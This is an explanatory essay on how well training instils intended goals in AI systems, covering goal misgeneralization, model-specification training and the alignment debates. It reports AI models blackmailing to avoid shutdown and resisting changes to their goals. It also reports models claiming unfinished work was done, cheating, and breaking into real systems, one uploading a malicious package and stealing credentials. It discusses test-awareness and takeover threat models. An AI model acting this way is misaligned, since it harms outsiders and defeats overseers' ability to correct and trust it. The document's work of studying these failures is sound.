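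An agent rewarded for approaching diamonds might learn to approach anything shiny instead. To prevent this, the developers swap other objects for the diamond and penalize the agent for approaching them. At this stage the agent knows nothing about its training, so it can't behave well just to protect some other goal. The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated chess games, to solving real-world mazes, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. The agent picks up other motives along the way, including a desire for power, but Turner expects the diamond shard, its learned motive to seek diamonds, to grow strongest because diamonds are present at every reward.

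Eventually the agent understands its own training well enough to see that further changes could make it care less about diamonds, and it guards against them. Its shards settle their conflicts by agreeing on one stable set of goals, with diamonds foremost. (It also kills everyone, which Turner accepts for this exercise, because the only test is whether the AI ends up wanting diamonds.)

The agent in this story steers toward typical examples of its own diamond concept, so nobody has to define a diamond. This avoids much of the ontology problem, though Turner still lists a version of it as open. An agent that thinks it is a robot may discover that it is software running on a server farm, and it's unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean to it.

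Soares was not persuaded. He argued that training focused on diamonds produces a robot that walks to diamonds and never learns to think. If the tasks demand thought, the rewards also reinforce goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent may also come to want glitter, or closeness to diamonds rather than their existence. Which of these goals survives reflection depends on how the agent resolves its conflicts, and it does not always side with its strongest urge. For example, most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, though some could drop a bomb that kills that many. On reflection, a person might decide to care about distant strangers as much as about people in front of them, or might decide that the reluctance to kill face to face was the mistake.

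Turner answered that his tasks do require thought, and that other motives can exist alongside a desire for diamonds. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, but saw that as a research question rather than a fatal flaw. If the agent mainly chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to, it will reject a plan to adopt goals that lead to fewer. This argument is convincing only if diamonds dominate the agent's decisions when it starts to reflect. One commenter suggested that motives tied to planning and reflection, such as curiosity or a desire for power, would have the advantage at that point, and Turner's story doesn't rule this out.

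Soares wanted to understand how to reliably aim an idealized mind at a simple target, whereas Turner wrote that he was not trying to build a diamond maximizer. Turner considered an agent that optimizes a single quantity like that "extremely hard and anti-natural". A method that often produced AIs that value diamonds would be real progress on target loading even if nobody understood why it worked, but it would give little assurance about an AI whose failure would be unacceptable.

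### Training with a correct reward

When Turner's developers swap other objects for the diamond, they create cases where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior. A simple example shows what can happen when such cases are rare. An agent earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and in 99 percent of the training mazes the cheese lies in the top left corner. An agent that always goes to the corner, and never comes across the cheese on its way there in the remaining mazes, has an average score of

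$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99.$$

In the training mazes, an agent that always finds the cheese averages a score of 1, and an agent that always goes to the corner where the cheese usually is averages at least 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can produce either agent. In mazes where the cheese is never in that corner, the cheese-seeker still scores 1 and the corner-seeker scores 0, even though the reward was correct in every training maze. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended one in training but different behavior elsewhere. An agent can learn a proxy goal without being a mesa-optimizer.

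Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems about such cases in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A maze counts as revealing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall more than $C$ short of the best score on the true goal. A share $\alpha$ of mazes are revealing in training, and a larger share $\beta$ are revealing after release. In all other mazes, pursuing the proxy perfectly is also best for the true goal. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any agent whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

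According to the first theorem, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can accept an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly after release and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. As in the example, the proxy-seeker loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each revealing maze, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. The theorem doesn't show how likely this outcome is, which depends on which of the acceptable agents a training method tends to find.

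The second theorem concerns a different training objective. An agent's regret in a maze is the gap between the best score anyone could get there and the score the agent gets. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average score of agent $\pi$ in maze $\theta$, its regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training searches for the agent whose largest regret in any maze is smallest. The corner-seeker's largest regret is 1, because it has that regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, however rare those mazes are. Since an agent can see which maze it is in, some agent does as well as possible in every maze, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. Any agent within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mixture of those mazes after release.

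Maximizing the agent's worst score would not be enough. If the cheese is walled off in one maze, every agent scores 0 there, so the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker have the same worst score. Every agent also has 0 regret in that maze, so it doesn't hide the difference between their worst regrets in other mazes.

The guarantee can hold even if developers don't know what the proxy goal is or which mazes would reveal it. But they must be able to train in those mazes once a search finds them, and the reward must be correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that real reward functions may be wrong in rare cases. This is a serious limitation because a search for high regret will often find such cases. The theorem also assumes that the search always finds the worst mixture of mazes, though the guarantee weakens only gradually as the search gets worse.

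To see how real training compares, the team built three small simulated worlds. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training has few keys and many chests, so an agent can learn to value keys for their own sake and keep collecting them even when it has more than it can use. The team varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001 to 10 percent, and included 0 and 100 percent for comparison.

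Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced proxy-seekers in the corner and key worlds unless at least about 10 percent of the mazes were revealing. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Methods that searched for high-regret mazes and trained on them more often did better in most cases, and all of them produced agents with the right goal in the corner world at 1 percent. The most advanced method, which also made random edits to its mazes, worked well in all three worlds at every share of revealing mazes above zero when the experimenters gave it the exact best score for each maze.

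Without those exact scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the key world. It had to estimate the best possible score from the best one the agent had achieved, and the agent seldom scored well by luck in mazes with few chests. The method therefore underestimated regret in those mazes, which mattered most. At a share of zero, the agent could learn the right goal only if the method's edits could create revealing mazes.

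Langosco and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of failure in 2022, in video games including CoinRun. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level tended to run to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin elsewhere in 2 percent of training levels prevented the failure. In the later experiments, a small share wasn't always enough, and the share needed varied a good deal from task to task. If no case where the two goals call for different actions is available before release, rewards alone cannot separate them. An agent might then have to ask an expert in unfamiliar situations, or developers might first explain the goal in text, as in model specification midtraining for language models.

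### The dispute over evolution

Long before these experiments, people who worried about proxy goals made the same comparison with human evolution that Ngo used in 2019. For instance, humans use contraception, and they love ice cream, which is sweeter and fattier than anything that existed when their tastes evolved.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who shares Turner's view of how values form, thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from this comparison. Evolution selected genomes, which set up the brain's learning process and its built-in rewards, but it did not directly select what each person learned to want. People like ice cream because eating it triggers those rewards. Modern humans are therefore new copies of a learning system, trained on different data, rather than a trained system that went wrong in a new situation. We should expect them to differ more from their ancestors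 than a single trained network differs between two settings. Evolution also could not attach a desire to the idea of genetic fitness, because ancestral humans had no such idea.

AI developers, by contrast, choose the data and the rewards, and training adjusts the network's parameters directly. Pope therefore concludes from the ice cream example that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, though he grants that this isn't easy when the reward function is a learned network. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also disputes the prediction that AI will repeat humanity's sudden rise in ability. That rise came when people began passing on substantial knowledge instead of losing nearly all of it at death. Developers already put most of their computing power into one large model, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

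Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and training differ, but think the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares how much information each process can store. Evolution had to fit its instructions for a brain into about 750 megabytes of DNA. That left no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, and genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them seem like good friends. Training can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so an AI can learn to sound friendly without becoming a friend. This is a plausible reason not to expect human kindness to appear in AI by accident, but it is a weaker reply to Pope, who is talking about developers who deliberately train for what they want.

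Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, since breeders, like AI developers, choose what to select for. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness, the results would probably be friendly in situations like today's, though this might break down at abilities far beyond ours. A MIRI staff member replied with the example of tigers. Selection made them hard for their prey to see, but they are bright orange to us because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Breeders also control only the traits they check, and they have produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

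The maze experiments support a better reply to Pope that doesn't depend on evolution. When the cheese was in the corner in every training maze, the developers followed his advice perfectly by never rewarding a bad action, and the agent still learned to go to the corner. Pope is right that developers have a remedy evolution lacked, because they can move the cheese, but they or their search method must first find a maze in which the cheese is somewhere else.

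## How well training gives language models a chosen goal

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behavior they want, such as conversations in which an assistant answers honestly. Some developers have also written a model specification, a document that describes how an AI should behave and why. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution.) These documents make language models a useful test of target loading, because researchers can compare what a trained model does with what its developers wrote.

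### Examples and the reasons behind them

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suspected that fine-tuning often fails in new situations because the examples don't determine which principle a model should learn. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on a large, varied set of AI-written documents about its specification.

In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples were chats in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from liking affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-America values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies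 on the same chats. The first copy came to prefer affordable options in areas the chats never covered, including art, transportation and fashion. The second came to endorse more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

Both copies trained on the same chats, so the chats can't explain the difference. The chats fit both values equally well, just as the mazes with cheese in the corner fit two goals, and the reasons in the documents determined which value each copy learned. Copies that trained on the documents and then on ordinary instructions that didn't mention cheese generalized less well than copies that trained on the documents and the chats. The documents seem to have supplied the value, and the chats seem to have made the model act on it.

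A taste in fashion is very different from a goal that an AI pursues even when it must give something up to do so. In a more realistic test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a specification that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools and no threat hidden in emails, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a very different setting.

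| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row shows a demanding baseline. It is based on deliberative alignment, an existing method in which the examples include the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The documents made a very large difference on the older model and a smaller one on the newer model.

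More fine-tuning data can shrink the documents' advantage further. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that the documents helped at every size. On Qwen2.5-32B, training with the documents gave about the same result with a fortieth of the examples. On Qwen3-32B, however, a large enough set of examples with reasoning brought misalignment close to zero without any documents. The test can't distinguish the methods at that point, so it's unclear whether the documents would help a developer who already trains on huge amounts of reasoning.

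The researchers also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules instead. Both additions made the models behave better. Given only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20 percent of the time. Subrules reduced this to 12 percent and reasons to 2 percent.

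Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which in tests sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think a model working as an agent fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

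The obvious remedy was to train on examples of good behavior, so the team generated situations much like the tests and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant never misbehaved. Averaged over tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The team then generated better responses by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to act transparently and respect rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still refused to misbehave, but now it also discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3 percent.

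Another set of training examples consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI has no harmful action of its own to refuse. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations brought the rate down to about 1 percent, as did roughly 85 million tokens of reasoned refusals. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment.

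The experiments don't quite establish that the reasons alone produced the improvement. As the last step in making the advice data, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent, barely better than the original 22 percent. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have improved other things about the answers.

Training on near-copies of a test can also generalize poorly to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the blackmail tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have learned to refuse in one kind of situation better than it learned the principle behind the refusals.

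### Side effects on other values

Even when training instills the chosen value, it may also change the model's other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. They fine-tuned separate copies of four open models, each on one value, then put each copy in scenarios where two values called for different actions.

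Suppose a model's actions fit value $v_2$ with an average score of $a$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ afterward, where 1 is a perfect fit. The study measures the effect of the training as

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

A value of 0.5 means training on $v_1$ closed half of the remaining gap to perfect adherence to $v_2$. A value of −1 means the model no longer acts on $v_2$ at all.

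Training on a value consistently strengthened that value, but the side effects were much harder to foresee. Developers could not predict them well from the wording of the values, because values with similar descriptions did not tend to affect each other in similar ways. The correlation between similarity of description and $G$ was only 0.05. Comparing the network's internal activity while it applied each value worked better, with a correlation of up to 0.45, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

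Liu and colleagues then trained models on sets of six values. Models usually held to their values better under pressure if the values in the set had similar internal representations. Similar written descriptions gave no significant advantage.

Real developers train on many values at once, so the side effects in their models may differ. Still, the results make it harder to treat a specification as a list of goals to load one by one. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and more prone to error, so a developer could succeed in training for warmth and still get a model it didn't want.

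### Later training and real use

Fine-tuning is often followed by reinforcement learning, which could undo its effects. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a small Claude model. They prepared one version with ordinary fine-tuning and three that had first trained on documents about the constitution, then trained all four with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. In separate experiments, a large set of such documents, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

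But rewards for harmless behavior encourage the same behavior as the constitution. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. They also have no systematic evidence about larger models, don't fully understand why the documents work, and can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they haven't tested.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in 2026, describes what may happen when later rewards are poor. It draws mostly on one user's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that are hard to check. The models often skipped the trickier parts of a task and reported that they had finished. One ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and said the job was done. On some kinds of very difficult tasks, Opus 4.6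 cheated well over half the time. The models usually admitted such problems at once when asked directly, which suggests they had the relevant information but left it out of their reports.

Redwood Research calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it more to a jumble of habits than to a deliberate plan. It mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If graders give high scores to work that only looks complete, training will strengthen whatever makes work look complete. If that explanation is right, this is an outer alignment failure, so it counts as a target loading failure only under Ngo's first, broader definition.

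Redwood Research is unsure how much of the problem would remain if the rewards were perfect, and says poor generalization may contribute. Its evidence comes from unusually demanding use of Anthropic models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. It gave a 70 percent chance that these particular behaviors would become much rarer within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like.

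Four incidents that Anthropic reported in September 2026 are harder to attribute to the rewards. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

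Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the environment was real. Anthropic's researchers then reran parts of the incident with clearer signs of reality. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

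Anthropic describes the behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. If anything, the models were too committed to the task and gave too little weight to avoiding harm to outsiders, which Anthropic also wanted.

The investigation found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards didn't directly encourage it. Adding more alignment exercises made it rarer. This looks more like a gap in what training covered than a reward for the wrong thing, though the evidence is too limited for confidence.

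### What behavioral tests cannot show

Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of behavior this serious. None of them included both a task with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether a system was real. Tests also have the same limit as the cheese mazes. If an honest model and a model whose goal is only to look honest would act the same in every test, developers can't tell from a perfect score which one they have.

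AI safety researcher Owain Evans has found that this can happen in practice. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, Evans tried several common remedies, such as corrective fine-tuning, on models that had become misaligned through training on bad data. The models then seemed almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but certain prompts often brought the misalignment back.

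Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do to a real target.

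Researchers also can't simply ask a model what it wants or believes. In July, Anthropic reported that its models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. By September it regretted making such a strong claim "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Kutasov and colleagues found a related problem in their own models, which gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what the models themselves think.

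Looking inside the network might eventually help reveal a model's goals. So far, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity has only weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Behavioral tests are therefore still the main evidence about a model's goals, and how much people can rely on them depends partly on how closely those goals have to match what people want.

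### How exact loading has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's goals must closely match the intended ones and that current methods won't achieve this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, breaks the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into steps. First, training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. Second, the world such an AI would most like to create is one that people would find basically worthless. Third, a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. The book adds that among so many drives "at least one is likely to be open-ended",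 so the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, agrees that extreme optimization for even slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world, and that current methods would probably instill goals that are wrong in this sense. But he thinks developers should aim to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue. He considers this less demanding than building an AI they could safely put in charge of the universe.

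In his view, refusals of this kind tolerate more error because they depend on judging actions rather than on pursuing an ideal outcome. An AI might care about "schmonesty" instead of honesty, a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty would keep the AI from going rogue, schmonesty may well do so too, as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, a program can sort photographs of cats reliably even if its concept of a cat is somewhat odd. If it had to create the most catlike image possible, it would be much more likely to find cases where its concept is wrong.

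Carlsmith also doubts that a single open-ended desire would be enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. The AI might have stronger motives against it, or might fear the consequences of failure. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume takeover would be so easy that any benefit would justify it. That may be true for a superintelligence, but it is much less plausible for AIs of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith hopes will help people align their successors.

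Carlsmith admits that refusals could fail in several ways. An AI that refuses to lie might find a way to seize power without lying. It might also give a refusal too little weight when the stakes are high, or so much weight that it becomes useless. Strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do, and his argument offers no extra protection against an AI that fakes good behavior during training. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives.

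The Mythos 5 incident, which came to light after Carlsmith's essay, gives some support to both sides. The model stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that it was attacking real systems, so it had some motive to refuse. But it had kept working for hours on the assumption that nothing was real, which conveniently made refusal unnecessary. A motive to avoid harm is much less useful if an AI can convince itself that no harm will occur.

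The two sides also disagree about how much can be learned from today's results about stronger systems. In Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the former AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replies in the same article that researchers have been working "on easy mode" because their models weren't yet really superhuman. Yudkowsky fears there won't be time for many attempts.

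Carlsmith's plan depends on getting good alignment research from AIs before they reach that level. Much of that research is hard to check, and Redwood Research found that models were most likely to make poor results look good when their work was hard to check.
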